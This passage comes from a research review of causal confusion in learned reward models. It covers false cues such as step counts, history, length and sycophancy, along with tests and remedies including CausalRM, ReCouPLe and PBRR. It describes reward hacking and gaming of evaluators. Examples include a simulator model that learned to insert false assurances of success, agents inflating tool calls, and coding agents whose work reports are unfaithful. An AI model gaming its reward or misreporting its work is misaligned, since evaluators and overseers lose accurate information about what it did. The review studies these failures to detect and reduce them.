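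When humans provided the labels, some of the unwanted incentives came from biases in those labels, which are not causal confusion in the strict sense. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The annotator also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, which produced "reward pits" where the agent got stuck in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive.

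People make similar mistakes when they write rewards by hand. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, attribute many of these mistakes to misjudging how small rewards add up, as when a racing agent loops through checkpoints for points and never finishes the race.

History could help a reward model avoid rewarding repetition. A model without memory cannot distinguish the first time an agent collects an item from the tenth, unless the scene has changed. A model with memory can withhold reward after the first time. But a count of past events could become a false cue. If the better players in the data had collected more items, the model might score every later step higher after each item, which would increase the reward for repetition.

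### Waiting for a step count

A policy can't make a step count rise faster, so it can exploit the count only by changing when the episode ends or where it is at a given time. Suppose the true reward is one point for every step at a target, but none of the runs in the data got there before step 60. A reward model that sees the step count may learn to reward being at the target only after step 60. A policy able to arrive at step 20 would then get no extra reward from the model for arriving early, and could lose 40 points of true reward by waiting until step 60.

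A reward model can also mislead a policy when the reward really does depend on time, if the model learns the timing wrong. In the Timer task, the agent loses a point for each step it spends in the treasure zone before step 50. If the model's learned memory ran ten steps fast, the agent would enter at step 40 and lose 10 points. Early and colleagues' agents did well on this task, so any such error must have been small.

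A network's features can encode elapsed time even when the step count is left out of its input. The network in *Safe Imitation Learning* received only four frames at a time, but in Breakout many of its 64 learned features changed steadily as the game progressed, so they tracked elapsed time. It was trained partly to predict how many steps separated two frames. The features probably depended on the missing bricks, in which case an agent could not make more time appear to have passed by idling.

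### Setting a flag without doing the task

In the doorway example, the learned reward might give 0.2 points for every step after the agent passes the doorway on the way to the target. If an episode always lasts 100 steps, an agent that passes the doorway at step 10 earns 18 points for having passed it, whether or not it goes on to the target. The agent still has a reason to continue if reaching the target earns anything more.

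The flag keeps the agent from finishing the task only under further conditions. Reaching the target might end the episode and cut off the bonus, or the reward model might have given the flag some of the weight that belonged to the target. If the target is truly worth 5 points but the model gives it only 1, and each of the 30 steps from the doorway carries an effort penalty of 0.05, the agent would lose 1.5 points to gain 1. It therefore stops at the doorway and misses a true net gain of 3.5 points.

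The closest documented cases are the drifting memory in the Key task and the calm water in Confusing Minigrid, but neither study reports a trained policy exploiting the false cue.

In the tomato-watering task from the table above, a robot's hand-written proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The robot has to stay in the sprinkler to keep earning the false reward. If the proxy instead set a permanent flag once all the plants appeared watered, one visit would be enough to keep the reward coming, as with a falsely registered key.

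## Do reward models for language models show the same confusion?

Reward models for language models do show the same confusion, at least about features of the text itself. They often score answers higher for being long, agreeing with the user or having a polished style, and a reward model that predicts preferences about as well as other models can still train a much worse policy. The evidence on history is more limited. A description of the user can change the score of an identical answer, and evaluators of AI agents sometimes accept a confident report as proof that the work is finished. But few experiments change the history while holding quality fixed.

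To build such a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The model takes a prompt and a response as input, and developers train it on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss. Many developers instead use a prompted judge, an ordinary language model with written instructions to grade a response or choose between two. A prompted judge has not learned from the preference data in question, so its biases may come from elsewhere.

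### Length, agreement and style

All three features accompany good answers. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, a user who is right deserves agreement, and people who know their subject often write well. Rewarding these features for their own sake leads to errors, and Moya and colleagues cite two founding studies of these errors. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that reward models often favour longer answers even when they are not more helpful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, persists in models trained with human feedback. Raters may like being agreed with, in which case part of the error is a bias in the labels.

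The benchmark RM-Bench tests the effect of style on reward models by comparing correct answers with subtly wrong ones, each written in plainer and more elaborate versions. The correct answer is the more elaborate one in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer is in the hard ones. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists results for 13 reward models. Accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 90.7% on the easy comparisons and from 34.5% to 53.0% on the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Because only the style differs between the two sets, the gap between a model's two accuracies is the minimum share of comparisons in which changing the style changes which answer the model scores higher. That gap ranged from 29 to 56 percentage points.

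The direction of a bias can depend on the subject matter. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports that existing reward models gave noticeably lower scores to longer math solutions. Some of this may not be bias, because the solutions answered different problems, harder problems probably need longer solutions, and the training loss does not determine the average score for each prompt.

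Results on agreement are also mixed. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) examined pairs in which only the preferred response adopted the user's framing without question. Reward models that had not trained on these pairs were markedly worse at predicting the preference, whereas a general bias toward agreement would have made them better at it. Complying with the user's request, by contrast, made a preference much easier to predict, but compliance is often what makes an answer useful.

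Prompted judges do not always favour length either. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) padded good answers with repeated sentences and asked a small language model to compare them with the originals. The judge chose the padded version in 3 of 40 trials in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). The sample is small, and obvious repetition is easier to reject than a long answer with a little extra substance.

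### What it takes to read preferences causally

A developer who wants to know whether a longer answer would please people more is asking what would happen under an intervention. Comparisons collected from ordinary use answer a different question, namely which answers people preferred among those they happened to see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the assumptions under which the two questions have the same answer:

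- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make whenever they faced that prompt and those two responses.
- No hidden confounding: which texts a person sees has no connection with how that person would judge them.
- Positivity: every prompt and every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

Text datasets don't come close to satisfying the third assumption, because they lack almost every possible response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace that assumption with two about features. Latent sufficiency means a limited set of features captures everything the reward depends on. Latent positivity means every combination of those features can appear. A model can then predict the verdict on a new response from old responses with the same features. These two assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, since data from several sources may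 allow weaker ones.

Latent positivity can fail in ordinary data. For example, complete answers are rarely short, and questions about work rarely get informal replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took the data for their experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset in which the two have a correlation of 0.63. Correlations strong enough to reduce accuracy in their experiment therefore occur in real data.

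The researchers tested hidden confounding with a dataset in which some people judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The first group mostly wrote requests for assistance, and the second wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers used synthetic labels for the missing combinations of goal and prompt type, which let them vary the share of examples in which the two matched. The reward model received the goal as an input.

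When goal and prompt type always matched in training, accuracy on mismatched examples fell just below 55% for all three designs tested. Including some mismatched examples in training helped every design. Giving each goal its own output layer helped further, as did adding an adversary to discourage shared features that revealed the goal. But neither change solved the problem when the training data contained no mismatches, because such data can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the prompt type.

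### Three remedies and what they must know

PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, requires a list of suspected cues and a way to score each one. A program counts a response's characters and measures the variety of its vocabulary, while a language model rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. If Φⱼ is the score for cue j, the training loss for the reward r is roughly

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ correlation(r, Φⱼ)²

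where σ is the logistic function. K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar cue scores and close to 0 when they differ greatly. The first term therefore demands a slightly larger lead in pairs where the cues cannot explain the choice. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, this strengthens a pair's effect on the weights by at most about 10%. The second term penalises any correlation between the reward and a listed cue within a batch of examples.

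PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model with the same base model and 87.0% for the best rival method. The rewards it assigned on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. However, its accuracy there was 90.6% on easy comparisons and 46.9% on hard ones. That 44-point gap is no smaller than the 42-point gap for Skywork-Reward, a model of the same size without PRISM. Style may still have mattered so much because formatting was not among the listed cues.

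Removing every correlation between reward and a feature such as length can also remove legitimate ones. If thorough answers are both better and longer, a correct reward will correlate with length. Helpfulness is an especially odd feature to decorrelate from reward, because a good reward model should correlate with it.

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, does not need a list. It splits the network's internal summary of a prompt and response into two sets of numbers, one meant for causal factors and one for everything else. Only the causal set determines the reward, and a penalty limits how much information that set can hold. An adversary is trained to predict the preference from the other set, while the network is trained to prevent this. Another training term requires the two sets together to preserve the original summary.

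CausalRM's split into a causal set and a non-causal set does not by itself identify causes. A false cue that predicts the labels lowers the loss if it enters the causal set, and the adversary pushes it out of the other set. Only the limit on information tends to keep it out of the causal set. Whether CausalRM rejects a cue therefore has to be tested case by case.

In one such test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. At test time, they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds, so it no longer predicted which response was preferred. The standard reward model's accuracy on dialogue fell from 70.6% to 59.2%. A model that always chose the response with the phrase when only one had it, and otherwise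 performed as before, would have scored about 62%, so the standard model was relying on the phrase almost completely.

CausalRM's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, from 72.3% to 70.6%. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without making the split, lost 4.0 points, which suggests that the limit provides much of the protection. The researchers treat the phrase as a sign of sycophancy, but it is a fixed string at the start of a response. Agreement with a user's mistaken belief can take many forms and may be much harder to filter out.

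The same study also reports a failure with text that resembles those in simulated robots. The table gives average results on two sets of mathematics problems. GoalRM, another earlier method, trains the reward model to represent the goal a response should reach.

| Reward model | Accuracy on preferences | Policy's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
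| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM predicted preferences only 1.8 points less accurately than the standard model, but the policy trained on it gave far fewer correct answers than the policy it started from. InfoRM's predicted reward and the share of correct answers diverged sharply during training. InfoRM was also less affected by the planted phrase than the standard model, so passing a test for one cue is weak evidence that a reward model is free of other errors.

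Moya and colleagues correct false cues by adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in the cue, with either one labelled the winner at random. If m is the difference between their scores, the average loss for the tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is lowest when m is zero. The strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), or 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 when they differ by one point and 0.96 when they differ by four. Selective tie learning uses this fact to save work. It first trains on ordinary comparisons, then keeps the ties to which the trained model assigns the largest score differences.

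Moya and colleagues tested the method by applying DPO to a language model with about a billion parameters. In one task, the model had to recommend hotels based on price, distance and star rating, while seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, correlated with quality. In the other, the safer of two responses usually contained more copies of an emoji. The researchers reversed both correlations at test time. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random.

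This method does not need a score for the cue, but it needs a way to change the cue without changing the answer's quality. Deleting emojis is easy, but making an answer less agreeable without changing whether it is true is much harder. If two answers presented as a tie actually differ in quality, they would teach the model to ignore that difference.

### When the user's past affects the score

In a conversation, the earlier turns are part of the prompt that both candidate responses share. Like a shared step count, they can cause errors in the reward model's comparison only by changing how the model scores some feature of the response.

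Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with a fixed response in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. They built psychological profiles from the posts of 1,667 Reddit users, then gave trained reward models identical responses with different user profiles. The scores changed with the profile, but in opposite directions for different models. For the same vulnerable user, one model gave its highest scores and another gave its lowest.

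The same response can suit one person better than another. But real differences in suitability should move the scores of competent reward models in roughly the same direction, so the disagreement suggests that at least some had learned arbitrary associations. The practical harm is less clear. If a profile raises the scores of all responses to a user equally, it does not change which response scores highest for that user. It can still affect training if the algorithm compares rewards across users, and Harry and colleagues warn that policies may accidentally learn to prioritize some users.

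Relevant history can also reduce accuracy when the reward model uses it badly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can choose the answer that suits a particular user. Simply adding a profile of the user's past interactions made them less accurate. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of inferring a user's current needs from their past interests. As with the scratching robot's previous position, the input contained useful information in a form the model could not easily use.

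*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared evaluators with users. 87 people chose between two answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to stored memories about them and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the answer without it 41.9% of the time, and called the rest ties. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, they preferred the answer with memory 34.6% of the time and the answer without it 49.3% of the time.

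Both prompted judges and trained reward models chose the answers with memory much more often than users did. On the clearer preferences, a prompted judge agreed with users 59.6% of the time and the trained reward models averaged 58.8%, close to the result of always choosing the more popular kind of answer. A small model fitted to users' judgments reached 72.8%. For comparison, people who had expressed a strong preference chose the same side 73.9% of the time when asked again three days later.

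Evaluators would produce this pattern if they treated personal detail as a sign of quality. But the two answers differed in content, so the pattern could also come from other disagreements about what makes an answer good. A stricter test would keep both answers fixed and vary only whether the evaluator's input includes the stored memories.

Earlier turns might also lead evaluators to overlook a bad ending. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on pairs of complete records of agents using software tools. They describe "compliance inertia", in which evaluators fail to penalise a final safety violation after a series of harmless, successful turns, but they give no rate for this error. On the 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests, the trained reward models that output a single score were right 49% to 59% of the time. With so few pairs, none of these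 results differs clearly from guessing. Prompted judges were right 41% to 85% of the time.

The errors may come from a preference for longer inputs rather than from the harmless turns. In these pairs, the rejected input was on average 1.8 times as long as the preferred one, so such a preference would produce the same mistakes. To isolate the effect of earlier turns, researchers would have to vary them while keeping the final request and response the same.

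### Steps and self-reports in agents' records

Two agents' records contain different histories, so a bonus for each step or tool call does not cancel out the way it would if both responses followed the same conversation. Wang and colleagues report an "effort bias" on tasks where the available tools were irrelevant, with evaluators often rewarding unnecessary tool calls over a direct answer. The preferred and rejected inputs had almost the same average length, so a simple preference for longer inputs is a less likely explanation. The study gives examples of the error but no rate, and does not report how it differed between trained reward models and prompted judges.

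Although trained models did badly on some tasks, the best of them was right 75.4% of the time on tasks where an agent had to recover from an error, compared with 74.9% for the best prompted judge. Explicit error messages may give a reward model a more reliable cue than the number of steps. KC proposes testing prompted judges directly by adding redundant steps to a correct record and checking whether the judge prefers the longer version, but reports no results from this test.

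The evidence on agents' own accounts of their work comes mainly from prompted judges. *OmniStepBench* (2026) identified 143 cases in which a judge gave credit that the record did not support. Many occurred because the judge treated plausible text as completed work, for example when an agent wrote something that looked like a tool call but did not use the tool. The audit examined only positive scores that triggered certain rules, so it does not show how common the error is.

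According to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Advani and colleagues earlier found that judges relied on confident language when deciding whether an agent's claim of completion was false. No version of the judge scored above 0.65 AUROC, so given one false claim and one true one, it would rate the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A learning system can exploit this weakness. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a language model trained to simulate agents' environments learned to insert assurances of success. These raised the judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate. The case resembles the flag that wrongly showed an agent had collected a key, except that here the learner could write the flag itself.

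More access to history can help a judge if its instructions direct it to the right evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, but it would flag the corresponding correct runs at the same rate because its input was identical. When Mohammadi told the same language model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct runs. Records from real agents are less tidy than those from a scripted support desk, so this result may be close to the best case.

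*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* proposes an experiment that would hold the quality of the work fixed. Evaluators would receive the same record of work with three reports: one that is accurate, one that overstates what the agent did, and one that hedges too much. The score for the work should be the same each time, while a separate score for the report should favour the accurate one. The overcautious report matters because an evaluator that penalised only false claims would reward agents for leaving things out.

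## How can reliance on a false history cue be found and reduced?

One can find a false history cue by changing the recorded history, keeping the current behaviour the same, and checking whether the reward model's score changes when it shouldn't. Reducing reliance on the cue is harder. The best remedy is probably data in which the cue and good behaviour don't always occur together. Other methods, including asking people to explain their preferences, have worked in simulation, but researchers have mostly tested them on cues such as colour rather than on history.

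### A paired test

Suppose the reward model gives each step a score R(s, a, h), where h is the history feature. Take a step from a recorded run, replace h with another value h′, and leave the state and action alone. The score changes by

D = R(s, a, h′) − R(s, a, h)

D should match the change in the true reward, which is zero if the altered part of the history does not affect how good the step is.

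In Early and colleagues' Key task, the agent earns one point for each step in the treasure zone if it has the key and nothing if it doesn't. The table lists four checks, with invented results for a model with two errors.

| Current step | Change to the history | Correct D | Model's D |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the treasure zone | No key → key | +1 | +1 |
| Elsewhere on the map | No key → key | 0 | +0.02 |
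| In the treasure zone, with the key | Step 30 → step 80 | 0 | 0 |
| In the treasure zone, without the key | 1 step in the zone → 40 steps in the zone | 0 | +0.6 |

The top row matters as much as the others because a reward model that ignored history would still get all three zeros right. A developer who checked only for zeros would choose that model over one that had learned what the key does.

Like the per-step bonuses described earlier, the 0.02 accumulates over an episode. An agent that picks up the key at step 10 of a 100-step episode gets 1.8 points from it. This is small compared with the dozens of points available in the treasure zone, but it would outweigh a treasure that gave one point only once. Developers should therefore multiply D by the number of steps for which a policy could keep the cue.

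This version of the test works only when the designers specified h themselves. A recurrent network's memory is a list of unlabelled numbers, so testers can't just set "has the key" to 1. Instead, they can give the network two different beginnings followed by the same ending. In the Key task, one beginning would go through the key zone. The other would start at the same place, take the same number of steps, pass just to the left of the zone and finish at the same spot. If both runs continue with identical states and actions, any difference between their later scores must come from the memory.

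The altered history should also be one that could occur. For example, an agent cannot be on the far side of the map at step 2, so an odd score for that combination of position and step does no harm.

Without a formula for the true reward, developers can show people the same pairs of runs, which begin differently but share an ending. If people judge the ending the same way after either beginning but the model scores it differently, the model is using a false cue. If people's judgments change too, the history is either a cause of good behaviour or a source of bias, and developers can't tell which from this test.

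*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses a related method to help people understand a learned reward. It takes part of a run by the trained policy, generates an alternative from the same starting state, and reports the average reward for each. Because the behaviour differs while the starting state stays the same, the method would need some changes to isolate a history cue.

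### Probe trajectories

The paired test detects only the cues that someone thought to alter. Hand-written runs, called probes, complement it by showing how errors build up over an episode.

Early and colleagues wrote four probes for the Key task. In two, the agent fetched the key and then waited in the treasure zone, once from each starting place. In a third, it wandered through the treasure zone before fetching the key. The model's memory tracked all three correctly but failed on the fourth, the long wait without the key described earlier, even though the model was the most accurate of their ten models of this design for the task.

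Held-out data can miss such an error. Suppose one test run in 500 contains a long wait without the key, and the model overrates that run by 10 points. This adds 10²/500, or 0.2, to the mean squared error. The Key models of this design had an average error of 0.39, so a mistake of this size could easily go unnoticed. If the test used random pairs of runs, only about 0.4% of the pairs would include that run. But a policy that learned to wait without the key would trigger the error in every episode.

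The misbehaviours described earlier suggest further probes. For the Key task, one probe could collect the key and stop, and another could do everything correctly but slowly. Speed and success usually go together in the data, so a reward model that treats speed as success will score the slow run too low. Comparing probes both at their natural lengths and over the same number of steps also separates a per-step bonus from an error about what the agent did.

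Probes can also reveal smaller faults. In the Timer task, the learned reward took two steps to switch from negative to positive instead of switching at once. When a probe moved in and out of the treasure zone around the time of this switch, the memory states followed its movements less clearly.

### Data that separate the cue from the cause

History often predicts the labels because the same policy, skilled or clumsy, produced the whole run. Switching policies halfway through breaks this link. For example, a clumsy policy could fetch the key and a skilled one could finish the run, or the other way round. If all four combinations of first and second policy are equally common, the early steps no longer reveal which policy is acting in the later ones, although they still affect where the second policy starts.

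The other variations depend on the cue:

- For a step count, episodes can start from saved states with the clock at different values, and comparisons can include late segments that are worse than early ones.
- For episode length, the data need long failures and short successes.
- For an event flag, some agents should pass the doorway and turn back, and others should reach the target by another route if there is one.
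- For event order, some agents should visit the treasure before the key.

A modest number of comparisons in which the cause and the history feature disagree can help a lot. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, raising the number of these from ten to 100 would cut the standard error of the history feature's weight from about 0.5 to 0.16.

Developers can also train the model on pairs from the paired tests it fails. If two runs differ only in an irrelevant part of their history, developers can label the pair a tie and use the loss that Moya and colleagues developed for text. This pushes the model towards what *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* calls causal invariance, where the reward doesn't change with non-causal attributes. The difference must be irrelevant, though, because a tie between a run that enters the treasure zone with the key and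 one that enters without it would teach the model to ignore the key.

The main drawback is that someone has to suspect the cue, produce the unusual runs and get them labelled. Some of these runs may be dangerous on a physical robot.

The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from other kinds of cue. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a robot trained by imitation learning pulled books from a shelf with 84% success after the demonstrations were rebalanced to weaken a link between background colour and pulling direction. For history cues in reward models, Early and colleagues suggested the obvious experiment, adding runs that visit the treasure without the key, but did not carry it out.

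### More questions, and better ones

Collecting comparisons of the policy's own behaviour should, in principle, expose whatever the policy is exploiting. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds. In each round they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original runs, added the resulting preferences to the training data, and briefly retrained both the reward model and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low.

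The study calls this a preliminary exploration and doesn't explain the failure, but the choice of pairs may have contributed. If the original set had 120 runs, the ten new runs in each round would have added 1,200 comparisons with old runs and only 45 with each other. Most of the new answers would show that the policy behaved worse than, say, an expert, but not which feature made it worse. The new runs in each round also came from one policy, so they probably resembled each other.

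Choosing better questions might help more. A question is useful when the reward functions that still fit the data disagree about the answer. Suppose two are equally likely, one that rewards having the key and one that rewards late steps. If both give run A a 95% chance of beating run B, the answer doesn't help choose between them. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the answer provides about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to tell which is right. IMPEC, the method tested on the rippling water, selects runs on the same principle.

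Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, ask about features that earlier teaching left unclear. In their simulations, a robot arm starts with ten demonstrations and a list of candidate features. A statistical check and a language model sort the list into features that the demonstrations taught well, features that they neglected, and features irrelevant to the task. The method then sets up a normal distribution over the reward weights that keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, is flat for the neglected ones, and is concentrated near zero for the irrelevant ones. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by expected information produces pairs of runs that differ in those features.

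Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, this method outperformed standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, measured by the true reward of the runs that each learned reward ranked highest. It also helped in a study with 12 people, as did telling them which feature the robot was unsure about. In that study, however, the researchers gave the method the correct sorting of features. In simulation, directing attention to a single neglected feature helped at first but then made the learned reward worse, because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others.

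To apply this to history, a designer could add the step count and event flags to the list as neglected features. The robot might then ask about two otherwise identical approaches to the treasure, one with the key and one without. Merker and colleagues did not test history features. Their reward is a weighted sum, so "in the treasure zone with the key" would have to be a separate feature. If the language model labeled the step count irrelevant, the step count's weight would start near zero, which is right for Key but wrong for Timer.

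### A penalty for leaving the data

An alternative to correcting the reward model is to discourage the policy from going where the model is unreliable. Tien and colleagues used the same kind of classifier that they had used to measure the KL divergence, and subtracted λ times its estimate from the learned reward. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 10, and none helped. Performance got worse, which they attribute to the policy exploiting the penalty as well as the reward.

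This is plausible because the classifier stayed fixed while the policy changed. The classifier had learned to recognise one kind of unfamiliar behaviour, but a new policy could behave unlike anything in either of the classifier's training sets, and the classifier's output might then be almost arbitrary. The result therefore doesn't rule out every such penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on the states and actions visited did improve true reward in their four tasks.

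If the classifier sees only the current state and action, it also cannot detect an unfamiliar sequence of familiar steps. For example, an agent waiting in the treasure zone looks the same at each step whether or not it has the key. To distinguish the two cases, the classifier would need the history as input and would have to learn what a normal history looks like.

### Asking people for their reasons

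A choice between two runs contains at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show why the person made it. Hwang and colleagues therefore attach a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe (ICLR 2026), uses the reason to limit which part of the score can explain the preference.

The method represents everything as lists of numbers of the same length. A trainable network turns a trajectory τ into φ(τ). A fixed language model turns the description of the task into θ and the reason into ψ. The score is the product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

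φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The score splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the preferred run has φ = (2, 1) and the rejected run has φ = (0, −1). The preferred run leads by 1.6 on r∥ and by 1.2 on r⊥. Training then combines three losses:

- The reason loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but applied to r∥ alone. A lead of 1.6 gives the right answer a probability of 83%, and training pushes the lead higher.
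- The consistency loss stops r⊥ from explaining the preference. One version, ReCouPLe-EC, penalises the squared difference in r⊥, here 1.2² = 1.44. A looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, only encourages the lead on r∥ to exceed the lead on r⊥, and adds the ordinary loss on the total score.
- The ratio penalty applies when |r∥| makes up more than a set fraction of |r∥| + |r⊥|. It keeps the reason from taking over the whole score, so that r⊥ can still describe the rest of the task.

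The main test used the two-cube tasks described earlier, in which the larger cube was always red for picking and blue for placing. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 comparisons per task and then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each model still preferred the run with the larger cube.

| Reward model | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained on one task | 54.0% | 83.0% |
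| Plain, trained on both tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons as an additional loss only | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 63.3% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 82.0% | 94.0% |

The model in the middle row adapts *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), in which people compare examples feature by feature and describe which features matter. It too learned to score runs by the stated reason, but nothing prevented the rest of its score from using colour. ReCouPLe's advantage depends on ruling out colour as an alternative explanation. Without the consistency loss, its average accuracy after the swap fell from 87.2% to 72.6%.

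The equations alone do not force the direction ψ to represent size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the trainable network could use that direction to represent redness and still satisfy all three losses. Here the two tasks share a reason but have opposite colours, so redness would give the wrong answer in one of them unless the network also learned to tell the tasks apart. The method therefore depends on both the reasons and data that break the correlation between size and colour.

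When the researchers added two more tasks, the plain model's average accuracy after the swap rose to 86.4%, almost as high as ReCouPLe-EC's 87.8%. But with camera images as input, accuracy across the four tasks was 98.5% with reasons and 70.5% without them.

ReCouPLe did not need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for only a quarter of them, ReCouPLe-EC was 78.3% accurate on colour-swapped picking. More comparisons also helped, raising its accuracy to 91.3% with 2,000 per task. In another test, where background colour was the false cue and the reasons varied from pair to pair, the looser version did better, with 79.3% on a pushing task compared with 23.3% for the plain model.

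All of these reasons were synthetic. In the cube tasks, a program attached a correct statement about size to every pair. Real people may give vague reasons, or mention something that did not decide their choice. The tests also did not include history cues, some of which would require changes to the design. The network encodes each step separately and adds the results over time. A reason such as "it got the key before the treasure" depends on order, which a sum over steps cannot represent unless each step's input includes a flag for the key.

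### Reasons from real people

Results from human reason labels are less clear. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected human answers to 350 comparisons of simulated off-road driving. For each choice, the annotator ticked reasons from a fixed list, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers then weighted its score by 0.1 or 0.2 and added it to a hand-written reward for reaching the goal.

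They also tested a regularisation penalty on large rewards and on changes in reward from one step to the next. In a blind comparison, three annotators chose between runs by different policies. The results below are for a weight of 0.2.

| Training of the reward model | Success rate | Annotators' preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
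| Choices and regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped when there was no regularisation, but regularisation alone did at least as well as the two combined on both measures. At the lower weight, though, the combination had a slightly higher success rate (78.3%, compared with 75.0% for regularisation alone) and almost the same preference rate.

Nayak and colleagues did not plant a false cue, so their study doesn't show whether human reasons reduce causal confusion. Their design also gives less protection than ReCouPLe, because the parts of the network that predict reasons and reward share features, but the reward can still use any other feature. The design resembles the method in the middle row of the cube table, which barely improved on the plain model.

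The regularisation could even encourage some false history cues. Before averaging, a reward of one point at a single step in the middle of a clip adds about 3 to the penalty: 1 for its size and 2 for the changes before and after it. The same point spread over the 50 steps after an event adds only about 0.02. When both rewards fit the labels equally well, the penalty therefore favours a small bonus that continues after the event. A flag for passing a doorway would mislead a policy through this kind of bonus.

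### Repairing a reward with feedback

Another approach keeps the existing reward and learns a correction to it. In Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a reward written by a person and add a learned term g(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state. In each round they train a policy on the corrected reward, compare its runs with those of a reference policy, and refit g. The reference policy doesn't have to perform well, and might come from simple rules or an older system.

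The loss treats a pair differently depending on whether the original reward already ranked it correctly:

loss(g) = preference loss + λ₁ × mean of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over correctly ranked pairs + λ₂ × mean of g(winner)² over wrongly ranked pairs

Suppose the original reward gives 18 points to an agent that stops after the doorway and 15 to one that reaches the target, but people prefer the second. The correction g could raise the winner's score or lower the loser's. The last term penalizes raising the winner's score, so g mostly lowers the score for stopping after the doorway. This is useful because the winning run often comes from a mediocre reference policy, and raising that run's score could reward its mistakes. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, so g can eventually make other changes if they are needed to fit the data.

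The researchers tested PBRR with simulated preferences on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering tasks described earlier. Within the number of comparisons they allowed, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and choosing questions by how much several models disagreed. When the researchers replaced PBRR's loss with the standard one, performance became less stable and average returns fell. They also proved that if the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that preferences are noiseless and based on regret, and that the corrected reward agrees with every comparison.

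PBRR collects comparisons on the latest policy, which Tien and colleagues also tried, without success. It differs from their work in its loss, its tasks and its starting point, which was a hand-written reward with a few serious flaws. PBRR could start from a confused reward model instead, but the study doesn't test this. The repair also didn't always last, as performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated with much longer training on the corrected reward.

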